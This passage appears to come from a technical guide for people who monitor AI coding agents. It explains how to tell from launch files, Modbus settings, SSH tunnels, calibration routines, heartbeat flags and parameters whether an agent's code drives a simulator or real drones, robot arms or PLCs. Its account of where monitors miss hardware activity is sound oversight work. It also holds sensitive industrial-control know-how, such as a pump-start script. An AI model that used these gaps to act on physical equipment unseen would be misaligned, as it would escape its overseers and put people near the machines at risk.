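This command could be for a real arm or for URSim, Universal Robots' simulator of the arm's controller. The mock-hardware setting is off by default, which suggests a real arm. However, the script that starts URSim prints the same address, 192.168.56.101, and the driver's simulation instructions then use the same launch file with that address. The instructions describe URSim as equivalent to the real robot as far as the driver is concerned.

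If the code still uses the example address, 192.168.56.101, it is slightly more likely to target URSim, but the agent may simply have copied the example. A `start_ursim.sh` command shortly before the launch makes URSim very likely. An address on a factory's own network suggests a real arm, but someone still has to check what is at that address.

Mock hardware is easier to recognise because the launch command includes `use_mock_hardware:=true`, or `use_fake_hardware:=true` in older versions and some other drivers. The robot's address then has no effect, so examples can use a placeholder. ROS's *Usage* fills it with the letter y, and Franka Robotics' *franka_ros2* uses `robot_ip:=dont-care`. A monitor that flags every `robot_ip` argument would raise false alarms on both examples.

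The launch command may also not show the mock setting. In Universal Robots' *Start the ur_robot_driver*, the robot description receives the address and the mock setting as arguments and passes them on, so a custom launch file could set either one without the user typing it. Other projects, such as LBR-Stack's *lbr_bringup* for KUKA arms, make the choice visible. It has a `mock.launch.py`, a `gazebo.launch.py` and a separate hardware procedure, which tells users to start in T1, the arm's reduced-speed mode.

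Missing functions can also show that hardware is mocked. With the Universal Robots driver, force control doesn't respond on mock hardware, and an attempt to switch an output pin reports a failure. This kind of clue becomes less reliable as simulators improve. In July 2026, a Franka release listed in ROS Index's *Package Summary* added force and torque data to its Gazebo plugin, so controllers that need the data now start in simulation as they do on the arm.

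### Unitree robots: one argument or one network interface

Unitree makes legged robots whose control library uses DDS directly. The company also publishes a simulator based on MuJoCo, a physics engine, with sample programs that work on both the simulator and the robot. One of them makes the four-legged Go2 stand up:

```
python3 stand_go2.py
python3 stand_go2.py enp3s0
```

When run without an argument, the program uses domain 1 on `lo`, the loopback interface, so its traffic stays on the computer. If the argument is the name of a network card, the program uses domain 0 on that card and commands the real Go2. A reader can therefore check the command in the shell history to tell whether the program targeted the simulated robot or the real one.

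The choice of network interface may not be in the shell history either. OpenMind's *CycloneDDS* puts it in a settings file for the DDS software. For Unitree simulation the file selects `lo`, and OpenMind recommends loading it from `.bashrc`, a script that runs whenever someone opens a terminal. A reviewer would need that file, or the running program's environment variables, to see which interface the robot code uses.

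The domain number alone is less reliable. Hugging Face's *Standalone MuJoCo Simulator for Unitree G1*, which simulates a humanoid robot, uses domain 0, the same as the real robot. Existing control code connects to it unchanged and exchanges motor commands and joint readings on the usual topics. Someone who had learned from the Go2 samples that domain 0 means hardware would mistake this simulator for the real robot.

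The network set-up is better evidence. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the G1's Ethernet address is fixed at 192.168.123.164, and a computer must use an address in the same range to reach it. If an agent or user gives the laptop's network card the address 192.168.123.200, someone is very probably connecting a robot. In the same software, the setting `--robot.is_simulation=true` selects simulation.

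### PX4 aircraft through ROS 2

ROS 2 programs usually reach a PX4 aircraft in one of two ways. The first is MAVROS, a node that translates between ROS messages and MAVLink. Its `fcu_url` argument ("flight control unit") is a connection string:

```
ros2 launch mavros px4.launch fcu_url:=udp://:14540@127.0.0.1:14557
ros2 launch mavros px4.launch fcu_url:=/dev/ttyACM0:57600
```

The first form is common with a simulator, and the second opens a serial connection over USB. The same exceptions apply as for any other MAVLink address. The serial path is also the default in MAVROS's PX4 launch file, so launching that file without setting `fcu_url` tries to open a real port.

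The second way is to publish PX4's own messages over DDS. A program called the Micro XRCE-DDS Agent (an ordinary relay program, nothing to do with AI) passes them between ROS 2 and the autopilot:

```
MicroXRCEAgent udp4 -p 8888
MicroXRCEAgent serial --dev /dev/ttyAMA0 -b 921600
```

Simulated PX4 connects to this program on UDP port 8888 of the same computer, so the first command is moderate evidence of simulation. It isn't conclusive, because a flight controller with an Ethernet socket can use the same port. The serial command is strong evidence of a physical link. In both cases the flight program publishes to the same topics, such as `/fmu/in/trajectory_setpoint`.

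*AI-Assisted Reproduction of FUEL on ROS 2 and PX4 Offboard* describes how a developer, using AI for much of the coding, converted FUEL, a program for exploring indoor spaces by drone, to ROS 2, tested it in simulation and then flew it on a real aircraft. The developer told the AI to leave the exploration algorithm alone, and the differences between simulation and hardware appear in how FUEL received its data. An adapter called `fuel_real_bridge` converted the real aircraft's lidar (laser distance sensor) and position data into the form FUEL expected, while the simulated lidar data arrived on a topic whose name began with `/airsim_node_fixed`.

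A reviewer who compared versions of the planner would have seen almost no sign of the move to a real aircraft. The adapter and topic names would have shown it, and the developer's notes for the AI might have too, since they kept the simulator's interfaces in `ProSim.md` and the aircraft's in `FlyCore.md`. Such notes are worth reading whenever an agent has them, but they record what someone planned, which may differ from what was connected that day.

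### Modbus ports, serial lines and device identifiers

Modbus code is closer to a MAVLink script, because the client must specify where the server is. With pymodbus, a common Python library, the two usual forms are:

```python
ModbusTcpClient("10.20.0.14", port=502)
ModbusSerialClient("/dev/ttyUSB0", baudrate=19200)
```

A serial client strongly suggests physical wiring, often an RS-485 cable shared by several devices. But on Linux, a path such as `/dev/pts/3` is a virtual port, which developers use to connect two programs on the same computer.

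Port 502 is the official port for Modbus over TCP, and pymodbus uses it if the code doesn't specify one. Linux normally lets only privileged programs open ports below 1024, so people who write test servers often choose 5020 or 1502. *Towards agnostic Operational Technology (OT) honeypot fingerprinting* included 5020 and 1502 in an internet scan because many honeypots (decoys that imitate real devices and record who connects) also use high port numbers by default.

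Port 5020 is moderate evidence of a test server, and stronger evidence if the address is 127.0.0.1. Port 502 is weak evidence of a real PLC, since software PLCs use it too.

Each request also contains a device identifier, from 1 to 247 on a serial line, which selects one device on a shared cable. In pymodbus the argument is now `device_id`; older code uses `slave` or `unit`. Over TCP, many devices ignore the identifier because the network address already identifies them. The identifier matters when the address belongs to a gateway, which passes network requests to a serial cable. Code that sends requests to devices 3, 7 and 12 at one network address was probably written for a gateway with real equipment behind it.

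The register map lists what each register and switch means. For example, register 40 might hold a pump's speed in tenths of a hertz. A detailed map with a plant's own equipment names shows that the author had a particular installation in mind, but the program may still be connected to a simulator, because a good simulator of the plant uses the same map. A script that writes 1, 2, 3 to the first three registers and reads them back looks like a test of the Modbus library.

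### Reading and writing

A Modbus request begins with a function code that determines whether the client can change anything. In Modbus, a "coil" is an on-off value that a client can write, whether or not a relay is attached.

| Function code | pymodbus call | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | `read_coils`, `read_discrete_inputs` | Reads on-off values |
| 3 and 4 | `read_holding_registers`, `read_input_registers` | Reads numbers |
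| 5 and 15 | `write_coil`, `write_coils` | Changes on-off values |
| 6 and 16 | `write_register`, `write_registers` | Changes numbers |
| 22 | `mask_write_register` | Changes selected bits of a number |
| 23 | `readwrite_registers` | Writes some numbers and reads others |

The function codes are almost no help in telling whether the target is real, but they do affect how much the answer matters. A single `write_coil` can start a pump, whereas a program that only reads is unlikely to move anything even on a live PLC, though very frequent requests can overload old equipment. Someone with limited time should trace the targets of programs that write before those of programs that only read.

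A successful write is also weak evidence of real hardware. For function codes 5 and 6, the normal reply repeats the address and value from the request, and a twenty-line test server can send the same reply. Even on a real PLC, the reply doesn't show that an output changed, because the control program may change the value back on its next cycle.

### Software PLCs, empty PLCs and tunnels

A software PLC runs a control program on an ordinary computer. Many have no physical outputs and are used only for testing. But OpenPLC, an open-source example, can run on a Raspberry Pi and switch the Pi's output pins, which can control relays. It can also send commands to separate I/O modules over Modbus. A client on the same Pi that writes to 127.0.0.1 may therefore start a real motor. To find out, the reader needs to check the software PLC's hardware settings and its list of connected modules, and then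 the wiring.

The opposite case is a real PLC with no process attached, such as a spare unit on a training bench. Its address, manufacturer and replies are genuine. Writing to a coil turns on a light and may switch a relay. That relay makes the PLC live hardware by the definition used here, even though the PLC isn't controlling a plant. You can't distinguish the bench unit from a plant's PLC by reading the program, or by inspecting the network traffic if the bench unit runs a copy of the plant's control program, so someone has to know where the PLC is.

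Tunnels hide distance. Engineers often reach a plant's network through an SSH connection that makes a remote port available on their own laptop. Take this program, which an agent has written to start a pump:

```python
import yaml
from pymodbus.client import ModbusTcpClient

cfg = yaml.safe_load(open("plc.yaml"))
plc = ModbusTcpClient(cfg["host"], port=cfg["port"])
plc.connect()
plc.write_coil(cfg["pump_coil"], True, device_id=cfg["unit"])
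```

The target is in `plc.yaml`. Here are two versions of that file:

```yaml
# version A
host: 127.0.0.1
port: 5020
unit: 1
pump_coil: 0

# version B
host: 10.20.0.14
port: 502
unit: 7
pump_coil: 112
```

Version A very likely connects to a test server, because the address is local, the port is a common test port, and the remaining values are the first ones anyone would try. Version B probably connects to equipment, because the separate address, the device number and the specific coil together look like the settings of a real installation. The port alone wouldn't show that. A plant simulator on another computer could have the same values, so it is still worth asking what 10.20.0.14 is.

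Now suppose the file has the host and port from version A but the unit and coil from version B. That could be a test server loaded with the plant's register map. It could also be the plant, if someone has run this command:

```
ssh -L 5020:10.20.0.14:502 engineer@plant-gateway
```

It forwards port 5020 on the laptop to port 502 on the PLC. A `LocalForward` line in the SSH settings file can do the same, and then the shell history shows only `ssh plant-gateway`. On Linux, `sudo ss -ltnp` shows which program is listening on each port. If `ssh` is listening on port 5020, the pump command is leaving the laptop, and the reader should treat the target as the real PLC until someone at the plant confirms otherwise. If a Python process is listening, it is much more likely to be a test server, and its source code is probably on the same machine.

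## Calibration and bench set-up routines

Besides addresses and launch settings, set-up routines can suggest that code targets real hardware, because most of them correct problems that a simulated machine doesn't have. Two real accelerometers of the same model give slightly different readings on the same table. Someone building a quadcopter can connect two motors the wrong way round. Many robot joints can measure how far they have turned, but not the position they started from. In a simulator, the sensors can be perfect, the motors are where the simulation places them, and every joint starts at a known angle.

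An accelerometer at rest measures only gravity. A perfect one reads 9.81 m/s² along an axis that points straight up, and −9.81 m/s² when that axis points straight down. If a real one reads 9.95 and −9.71, its offset is half the sum of the two readings, or 0.12 m/s². Its scale factor is the true difference between the readings, 19.62, divided by the measured difference, 19.66, or about 0.998. Left uncorrected, the offset would make an autopilot that relied on the accelerometer alone misjudge its position by 6 metres after ten seconds.

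ArduPilot's *Accelerometer Calibration* describes the procedure as mandatory, but someone may have calibrated the board months before the agent was involved.

### MAVLink's calibration commands

Most MAVLink calibrations start with `MAV_CMD_PREFLIGHT_CALIBRATION`, command number 241. ArduPilot's *Sensor Calibration* lists what its parameters do:

| Parameter | Value | Effect in ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
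| 1 | 1 | Calibrates the gyroscopes, which measure rotation |
| 3 | 1 | Calibrates the barometer, and the airspeed sensor if there is one |
| 5 | 1 | Starts the full accelerometer calibration, in six positions |
| 5 | 2 | Corrects the board's idea of level |
| 5 | 4 | Runs a simple accelerometer calibration, in one position |
| 5 | 76 | Accepts the existing accelerometer calibration without repeating it |
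| 6 | 1 | On a copter, measures how the motors disturb the compass |

In pymavlink, the full accelerometer calibration starts like this:

```python
drone.mav.command_long_send(
    drone.target_system, drone.target_component,
    mavutil.mavlink.MAV_CMD_PREFLIGHT_CALIBRATION,
    0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
```

The autopilot first calibrates its gyroscopes, and the whole command fails if someone is handling the vehicle or it is vibrating. It then sends `MAV_CMD_ACCELCAL_VEHICLE_POS` with a number from 1 to 6 that stands for a position: level, left side, right side, nose down, nose up or upside down. A person puts the vehicle in that position, and the program returns the same number to confirm it. After the sixth position, the autopilot sends 16777215 for success or 16777216 for failure.

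In *Pixhawk accelerometer and compass calibration though pymavlink*, a forum user sent the position command to a real Pixhawk and got only a failure code, probably because the command just confirms a position during a calibration that command 241 has already started. A log with failures like this and uneven pauses of several seconds between positions suggests that someone was turning a physical object, while six confirmations within a second suggest an automated test.

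The compass has its own calibration command, `MAV_CMD_DO_START_MAG_CAL` (number 42424). While it runs, someone turns the vehicle through many directions and the autopilot reports a completion percentage for each compass.

One of these commands alone is weak evidence. ArduPilot's page gives versions of the gyroscope, barometer, simple accelerometer and compass commands to paste into MAVProxy for testing in SITL. ArduPilot's *Calibration* lists shorter MAVProxy forms, such as `accelcal`, `gyrocal` and `magcal`. It also explains that the autopilot calibrates its gyroscopes and pressure sensor automatically when it receives an arming command, so even a real vehicle needs no separate command for that step.

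### Measured offsets in parameter files

The numbers that calibration leaves behind can be more informative than the calibration command. Paparazzi UAV's *Sensor Calibration* shows an example vehicle file with accelerometer offsets of −40, 32 and −33 and scale factors of 2.45746358482, 2.46030721866 and 2.46583755829. The scale factors differ by about 0.3 per cent. It's hard to see why anyone would invent such numbers, so they are good evidence that someone once measured a real chip.

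Calibration values aren't good evidence that the code is now connected to a real aircraft. Paparazzi UAV notes that the board doesn't have to be in an airframe for accelerometer calibration, because the result depends only on the chip. Engineers also load a real aircraft's parameters into a simulator so that the simulator behaves like it. ArduPilot's *Using Simulation Parameters to Control the Simulation* recommends replacing the default parameters with values for the desired vehicle, which `param load` does in one line.

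A non-zero calibration offset doesn't show that a real sensor ever existed. ArduPilot's default settings for a simulated quadcopter include compass offsets of 5, 13 and −18, which match errors deliberately built into the simulator.

PX4 files have a better clue because they store an identifier for the sensor that each calibration belongs to. When PX4 runs as a simulation on an ordinary computer, its start-up script sets `CAL_ACC0_ID` to 1310988 and `CAL_MAG0_ID` to 197388, which identify PX4's simulated accelerometer and compass. A file with these identifiers was probably saved during a simulation, even if it came from a physical board.

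Code can also write offsets directly. MAVLink's *Dialect* lists `SET_MAG_OFFSETS`, an old message for setting compass offsets, and `MAV_CMD_PREFLIGHT_SET_SENSOR_OFFSETS`, which replaced it in 2014. A script that sends irregular values this way is restoring an earlier measurement, so the reader should look for their source.

### Calibrating a simulated vehicle

Autopilot developers have to test the calibration code too, and they do it mostly in simulation. For the compass, ArduPilot has a special vehicle model:

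```
sim_vehicle.py -D -f plane --model calibration --console --map
```

Typing `servo set 5 1250` then starts a "compass dance", ArduPilot's term for turning the simulated vehicle so that the calibration can collect readings. ArduPilot's *MAVProxy modules* also describes `sitl_accelcal`, which reads the autopilot's instructions and puts the simulated vehicle in each position, and `sitl_magcal`, which rotates it for compass calibration.

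PX4's *SIH Simulation* describes a similar command, `simulator_sih orient all`. It holds the simulated vehicle still on each side for 10 seconds and then rotates it for another 10, which is enough to complete either calibration. Any of these helper commands is strong evidence of simulation, because a command like `orient left` can't turn a real drone on its side.

A calibration routine may run without any aircraft, real or simulated. QGroundControl, a widely used ground station, has test code that imitates PX4's replies during calibration. The *MockLinkPX4Calibration Class Reference* includes functions for the compass, accelerometer, barometer, gyroscope and level calibrations. Some of these functions take a setting that makes the calibration fail, so even a failed calibration may come from a test.

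People also calibrate simulators because something has gone wrong. In *Custom Gazebo PX4 Model in SITL*, a PX4 user building a new Gazebo model accidentally lost the compass calibration, and the model would no longer arm. The user tried to recalibrate by changing the model's position by hand in Gazebo, but the procedure timed out. Someone who saw only the calibration attempts in a log could easily have thought the user was working on a real aircraft.

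### What happens on a real board that runs a simulation

A board that flies a simulated aircraft is awkward to calibrate. *Airframe Calibration HITL* describes a hardware-in-the-loop simulation in which QGroundControl prompted the user to calibrate the sensors of a real Pixhawk Cube. The sensor data came from Gazebo, so moving the board on the desk wouldn't have helped, and the user couldn't pick up the simulated quadcopter to hold it in the required positions.

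With simulation on the flight controller, calibration can do harm. PX4 once allowed it in this mode, and ttechnick (2026), a PX4 developer, explained that it did nothing for the simulation but spoiled the real vehicle's calibration when the board went back to normal use. In April 2026 ttechnick proposed a change that rejects the request, and tested it three ways:

- PX4 refused calibration when the simulation ran on a flight controller.
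- It allowed calibration when the simulation ran on a computer.
- It allowed calibration on a normal board with real sensors.

PX4's simulation guide now describes the same behaviour. If a recent PX4 board accepts calibration over a serial link, it isn't running PX4's on-board simulation. A refusal is ambiguous unless the reply gives the reason, because PX4 can also refuse when the vehicle is armed or the command is badly formed.

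Auterion, which sells PX4-based flight computers, tells users in *Physical Skynode* that they can take off without calibrating when the board is flying a simulated vehicle. The ground station may still show a calibration warning, because the simulated vehicle doesn't override the board's existing calibrations, but the simulation turns off some pre-flight checks. A flight that goes ahead despite a calibration warning is therefore a small clue that the vehicle is simulated.

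When ArduPilot runs a simulation on a real flight board, the real and simulated aircraft share one set of parameters. ArduPilot warns that this causes calibration problems and tells users to wipe and rewrite the parameters when they switch between the two. Users can still calibrate sensors during such a simulation. *SITL on Pixhawk Cube Orange*, by the student drone team SUAS IITM, describes recalibrating the compass in one after a "compass not healthy" warning. The warning went away after the team recalibrated and corrected the simulated altitude, and the team thought the wrong altitude had caused it.

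### Motors, radios and batteries

A speed controller turns the autopilot's throttle signal into power for a motor. Many speed controllers have to be calibrated to the signals for zero and full throttle. Lynxmotion, a robot-kit maker, describes doing this by hand for one motor at a time, with a radio receiver and a battery connected. ArduPilot can also calibrate all the controllers at the next start if a parameter is set. Newer digital speed controllers don't need this step, so its absence doesn't suggest a simulator.

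A quadcopter also needs the correct motor at each corner, with two turning clockwise and two anticlockwise. To check, someone removes the propellers and spins the motors one by one. A program can spin them with `MAV_CMD_DO_MOTOR_TEST`, which ArduPilot lists as supported.

| Routine | Trace in code or settings | Does it also happen in simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-controller calibration | `ESC_CALIBRATION` set to 3 in ArduPilot | Hardly ever |
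| Motor test | `MAV_CMD_DO_MOTOR_TEST`, or `motortest` in MAVProxy | Yes, when developers test the command |
| Motor reassignment | Changes to `SERVO1_FUNCTION` and its neighbours just after a motor test | Seldom, except with a home-made vehicle model |
| Receiver pairing | `MAV_CMD_START_RX_PAIR` | Hardly ever, as there is usually no receiver |
| Radio calibration | Uneven limits, such as `RC3_MIN` 1094 and `RC3_MAX` 1931 | Sometimes, as people fly simulators with real transmitters |
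| Kill-switch mapping | `RC_MAP_KILL_SW` in PX4 | Sometimes, to test an emergency stop |
| Battery scaling | A measured value in `BATT_VOLT_MULT` | Hardly ever |

Copying a parameter file also copies the settings in this table, so a change made during the session is better evidence than a value that was already in the file.

For radio calibration, a ground station records the lowest and highest value of each channel while someone moves the sticks. ArduPilot doesn't run this routine itself. Parameter 4 of command 241 only sets a flag that prevents arming during the calibration.

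The kill switch on the transmitter stops the motors at once. Someone has to map it to a channel and then test it. Parallax's instructions for its ELEV-8 drone include a similar check for the disarm switch, which should immediately disarm the drone and brake the motors. Returning the switch within one second rearms the drone, which the operator needs to know before attaching the propellers.

Battery scaling is perhaps the hardest of these routines to explain if there is no physical device. The autopilot measures a reduced voltage and multiplies it by a constant to get the battery voltage. If a multimeter shows 16.40 volts and the autopilot reports 16.10, a multiplier of 12.02 must be changed to 12.02 × 16.40 / 16.10, or about 12.24. An agent that asks the user for a multimeter reading and then changes this parameter is almost certainly working on a physical battery circuit.

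### Joint zeros and camera positions

Many robot arms need homing, in which the arm moves each joint slowly to a switch or mechanical stop and the program stores that position as a reference. In LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot software, the command `lerobot-calibrate` takes the arm's type, serial port and name, and a person then moves the joints by hand to the middle of their range and through the full range. The program saves an offset and limits for each motor. A new calibration file with irregular limits is strong evidence of a physical arm.

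Agents do some of the calibration and set-up themselves. Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw*, a 2026 news article, describes how the owners of a LeRobot arm spent hours trying to connect and calibrate it, and nearly broke the motors by overheating them with wrong settings. They then used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex configured the connections, calibrated the joint positions and wrote a Python script that found and gripped a red ball. The connection and calibration steps, which came before the script, would have been a better sign of real hardware than anything in the ball-finding code.

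If a camera guides the arm, the program also needs the camera's position and angle relative to the arm. The usual method is to move the arm to a dozen or more positions and photograph a printed pattern from each. Using pairs of these positions, the program solves AX = XB, where A is the gripper's movement between the two positions, B is the camera's movement, and X is the unknown position and angle of the camera on the gripper. OpenCV, a common image library, provides the function `calibrateHandEye` for this.

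Camera calibration is only moderate evidence of a real camera, even when the agent clearly doesn't know the camera's settings beforehand. A simulated camera's settings are specified in the simulator's model, but the agent may still have to work them out. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, Claude Fable 5 had to control a simulated drone and worked out the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees from the lines between floor tiles in a simulation video.

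### Flashing firmware and opening the port

Flashing means writing new firmware into a board's permanent memory. For PX4, the build command that does this ends in `upload`, as in `make px4_fmu-v6x_default upload`. For ArduPilot, `./waf configure --board CubeOrange` selects a physical board, while `--board sitl` selects the simulator, and `./waf copter --upload` builds and flashes the firmware. The output is stronger evidence than the command. If it shows that the uploader found a board, erased it, wrote the firmware and verified it, a physical board was almost certainly connected.

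Bitcraze's *Embedded development with AI agents* shows an agent doing this routinely. Bitcraze makes the Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone. One of its engineers wrote a command-line tool that lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flash the drone, reset it, read its text output, change parameters and stream measurements. In the example, the user gives the drone's radio channel and asks for a new measurement of free memory. Claude Code writes the firmware change, flashes it over the radio and checks that the measurement appears. None of this requires the drone to fly, so a monitor that looks only for take-off commands would miss the whole session.

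Agents can also do this with machines that nobody designed for it. According to TechRadar's *Claude just reverse-engineered a 1994 Jeep Cherokee*, a developer connected Claude to the Jeep's engine computer through a $3 Arduino. Claude copied the computer's memory, found a program setting that reduced fuel delivery in some conditions, and changed it. A saved copy of a device's memory, or a script that reads it address by address, strongly suggests real hardware unless there is evidence that the file came from the internet.

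Flashing firmware proves that there is a board, but the board may not control a real aircraft. ArduPilot's `sitl-on-hw.py` script, for example, uses `--upload` to put a simulation on a real flight controller. The reader should check which firmware went onto the board as well as whether the upload worked.

On Linux, a program needs permission to open the device before any of this can happen. Common traces of this setup are `sudo usermod -a -G dialout $USER`, which gives a user access to serial ports, and a command that removes ModemManager, a background program that can interfere with those ports. Both are weak evidence of real hardware, because people also run them while installing QGroundControl and then use only a simulator. A permission rule that contains a particular board's USB IDs is much stronger evidence.

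### Steps that a person does by hand

Some of the most important set-up work never appears in the agent's code. Lynxmotion's guide describes reversing a motor by swapping two of its three wires. A build manual from Northern Arizona University tells the builder to check the motors' order and direction against the propellers. According to ArduPilot's *Arming the motors*, a person can arm a copter by pressing the safety switch, then holding the throttle down and the rudder right for five seconds.

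Calibration often happens in a ground station. QGroundControl's *Sensor Setup (ArduPilot)* has a button for each sensor, marked green if the sensor is already calibrated and red if it still needs calibration. Someone can calibrate every sensor this way without leaving a record in the agent's session or the shell history. The agent can find the results by reading the vehicle's parameters.

The agent's conversation is sometimes a better place to look than its code. It may contain a photograph of the wiring, a complaint that one motor is hot, or an instruction to take the propellers off, all of which suggest real hardware. A script line such as `input("Put the drone on its left side, then press Enter")` suggests the same, because a simulator test seldom needs to wait for a person to move something.

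### Jake DeCamp's drone

DeCamp's *Autonomous Drone Buildout* (June 2026) describes moving a drone project built with Codex from simulation to a real aircraft. The software had already flown in simulation, and DeCamp had then added missions and vision. The aircraft was a Holybro S500 quadcopter with a GPS receiver, a telemetry radio and a Pixhawk 6X running PX4. A separate handheld transmitter let a person take control.

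Codex connected to the aircraft through droneserver, a program that provides drone functions to a language model as tools. droneserver used MAVSDK and the telemetry radio, at `/dev/cu.usbserial-DU0EFM6C` and 57600 baud. DeCamp kept this phase read-only. The software read telemetry, health and status from the real aircraft through the same tools that had worked in simulation.

DeCamp had just soldered the remote-control antenna and screwed on the propellers when he carried the drone into the backyard for its first flight attempt. It armed normally, but when DeCamp gave it throttle, it lost two propellers and fell over while the other two kept turning. The transmitter's kill switch didn't work because of a mapping mistake, so DeCamp had to run to the drone and disconnect the battery by hand.

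The diagnosis concerned the match between propellers and motors, the kind of fault that can't occur in a simulator unless someone models it. DeCamp then set stricter conditions for another flight:

- droneserver had to return real telemetry over the radio.
- QGroundControl had to show a sensible layout for the arming, kill, return and flight-mode switches.
- PX4 had to refuse to fly without a good GPS signal and a valid home position.
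- The drone, held down with its propellers on, had to stay stable as the throttle increased.

Only after that came a small hover under manual control, and this time it worked.

DeCamp's account gives two slightly different orders of events. The opening summary puts the radio link and the safety work before the failed hover, so the traces of hardware would appear like this:

1. a device path with the radio adapter's own identifier, and a matching baud rate
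2. telemetry and health readings from the aircraft
3. switch assignments, such as channel 5 for arming, and stricter PX4 settings
4. the first powered movement, which failed
5. a correction to the propellers or motors, a restrained test and a successful hover

In the more detailed story, the backyard attempt came soon after the soldering, and the radio link was among the conditions that followed. If that order is right, the motors threw two propellers before the agent's software had any contact with the aircraft.

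In both versions DeCamp raised the throttle by hand, so the most dangerous moment in the project did not require an arming or take-off command in the agent's code. A monitor that checked only for such commands could have missed it. In the first version, an alert on the new device path would have arrived before the accident. In the second, only the conversation or a person nearby could have given any warning.

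Set-up routines also differ in how much warning they give before hardware moves. Permission rules, flashing, sensor calibration and radio settings can appear days before any movement. *Hardware*, a test plan from a student drone team at the University of Texas at Austin, puts flight-controller calibration, motor direction and transmitter checks on a test stand before any hover in a cage or flight in a field. An arm's homing routine gives almost no warning, because homing is itself a powered movement. Some clues appear only after movement. ArduPilot's `compassmot` routine runs the motors to measure how their current disturbs the compass, so if its results are in a real vehicle's parameter file, the motors have already turned.

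## What the connected vehicle reports about itself

A reply over the link is better evidence than a calibration file or a connection string, because it comes from whatever is connected at that moment. A calibration file shows that someone once set up a board, and a connection string shows where a program was meant to connect. If someone switches a telemetry router from a simulator to a USB cable, the agent's code stays the same but some of the replies change.

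Most of a connected vehicle's replies don't show whether it is real, because a simulator sends them too. Even a report of a faulty sensor can come from a simulator, since developers simulate faults on purpose. The useful replies are the few that only simulation firmware sends and those that identify the board.

### SIMSTATE and SIM_STATE

A simulator has the vehicle's exact position, which a real autopilot has to estimate from sensors. ArduPilot can send the simulator's figures in a message called SIMSTATE (number 164), so that developers can compare the autopilot's estimates with them. MAVLink defines the message as the status of the simulation environment, if there is one. It contains the aircraft's angles, accelerations, rotation rates, latitude and longitude. A second message, SIM_STATE (number 108), adds altitude and velocity. The names differ only by an underscore, so a log search should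 cover both.

The functions that send these messages are in ArduPilot's source file *SITL.cpp*. The compiler includes them only if the build option `AP_SIM_ENABLED` is on, and ArduPilot leaves simulation out of its normal firmware for flight boards. A SIMSTATE message is therefore strong evidence that the autopilot is flying a simulated aircraft.

A log without SIMSTATE is much weaker evidence that the vehicle is real. ArduPilot's *MAVLink Messages*, a list generated from the source code for its ground vehicles, includes both messages among those a program can request, but not among those the autopilot sends unprompted. SIMSTATE belongs to a group of messages whose rate depends on a parameter with a name ending in `_EXTRA1`. If that rate is zero and no program requests the message, even a simulator won't send it.

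### The simulation flag in the heartbeat

Every heartbeat includes a number called the base mode, which is a sum of flags. MAVLink assigns 128 to "armed" and 32 to hardware-in-the-loop simulation. A base mode of 161 is 128 + 32 + 1, so that vehicle is armed and in simulation, while 129 means armed without the simulation flag. (The 1 only marks an autopilot-specific mode.)

MAVLink defines the hardware-in-the-loop flag (`MAV_MODE_FLAG_HIL_ENABLED`) to mean that all motors and actuators are blocked while the software runs normally. It is the only common signal directly about movement, and every heartbeat includes it, so nobody has to request it. But it reflects a software setting and doesn't measure whether a motor has power.

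A missing flag is only weak evidence of real hardware, because PX4 lists the flag with the messages it exchanges with simulators over MAVLink, and the current version of Gazebo doesn't use those messages. Someone who can record the link between PX4 and an older simulator may see better evidence: `HIL_SENSOR` messages, which carry simulated readings to the autopilot, and `HIL_ACTUATOR_CONTROLS` messages, which MAVLink defines as control outputs sent from an autopilot to a simulation.

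The heartbeat also identifies the autopilot, with 3 for ArduPilot and 12 for PX4. A value of 8 means the sender isn't an autopilot (it may be a ground station on the same link), so a monitor should ignore its flags.

### Board and firmware identifiers

A program can request an `AUTOPILOT_VERSION` message from the vehicle. The file that defines the message's layout, ROS's *mavlink_msg_autopilot_version.h*, lists fields for the firmware version, a board version, vendor and product numbers, and a unique identifier if the hardware provides one.

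The board number can help distinguish real hardware from a simulator, but the firmware version can't, because the same release runs on a laptop and on a drone. ArduPilot's *GCS Resources* describes a public catalogue that matches board numbers to firmware files. For example, 121 is the OMNIBUSF7V2 flight controller. A reply with a listed board number strongly suggests a physical board, and if the unique identifier matches one recorded from a particular aircraft, it is probably that aircraft's board.

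A non-zero unique identifier doesn't by itself show that the vehicle is real hardware, because PX4's simulator build also supplies one. The build adds the vehicle's system number to a fixed value so that simulated drones can be told apart.

The identifiers are also only as reliable as the program that sends them. In *MAVLink-compatible ground rover*, a post on PX4's forum, a developer describes a Python program that sends heartbeats, positions, battery readings and `AUTOPILOT_VERSION` as a vehicle would. The program simulates the rover's motion and reports the simulated position, but it also forwards commands over a serial cable to an Arduino that controls motors. The system may therefore turn real wheels even though it has no ordinary autopilot.

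### Parameters that only make sense in simulation

A monitor can also read the vehicle's parameters. As with calibration values, parameters the vehicle returns on request describe the firmware now running, but those in a saved file may have been copied from elsewhere.

| Parameter | Value | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Names beginning `SIM_`, in ArduPilot | Any | Simulation firmware, strongly |
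| `SIM_RATE_HZ`, in ArduPilot | 1200 or 400 | 1200 is the default on an ordinary computer and 400 on a flight board |
| `AHRS_EKF_TYPE` and `GPS1_TYPE`, in ArduPilot | 10 and 100 | Simulated sensors, strongly |
| `SYS_HITL`, in PX4 | 1 | A real board that gets sensor data from an outside simulator |
| `SYS_HITL`, in PX4 | 2 | A real board that runs its own physics model |

The first two rows come from *SITL.cpp*, the third from ArduPilot's instructions for simulation on a flight controller, and the `SYS_HITL` values from PX4. `SIM_RATE_HZ`, the number of simulation steps per second, helps show whether the simulation is running on a laptop or on a flight controller, which SIMSTATE alone doesn't show. Users can change the rate, so it should be checked against the board number.

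`SYS_HITL` controls simulation on real boards, so a value of 0 doesn't rule out PX4 running in simulation on an ordinary computer. PX4's instructions also call for a reboot after setting the parameter. If an agent sets it to 2 and reads back 2 before rebooting, the board may still be using its real sensors and motor outputs.

Ordinary telemetry can provide weak additional evidence. ArduPilot's simulator defaults to a battery voltage of 12.6 volts and 10 GPS satellites. If both figures stay the same through a ten-minute flight, the flight is probably simulated, because a real battery's voltage falls under load and satellites come in and out of view. A single reading of 12.6 volts could just as well come from a real, fully charged three-cell battery.

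### Canberra and other default positions

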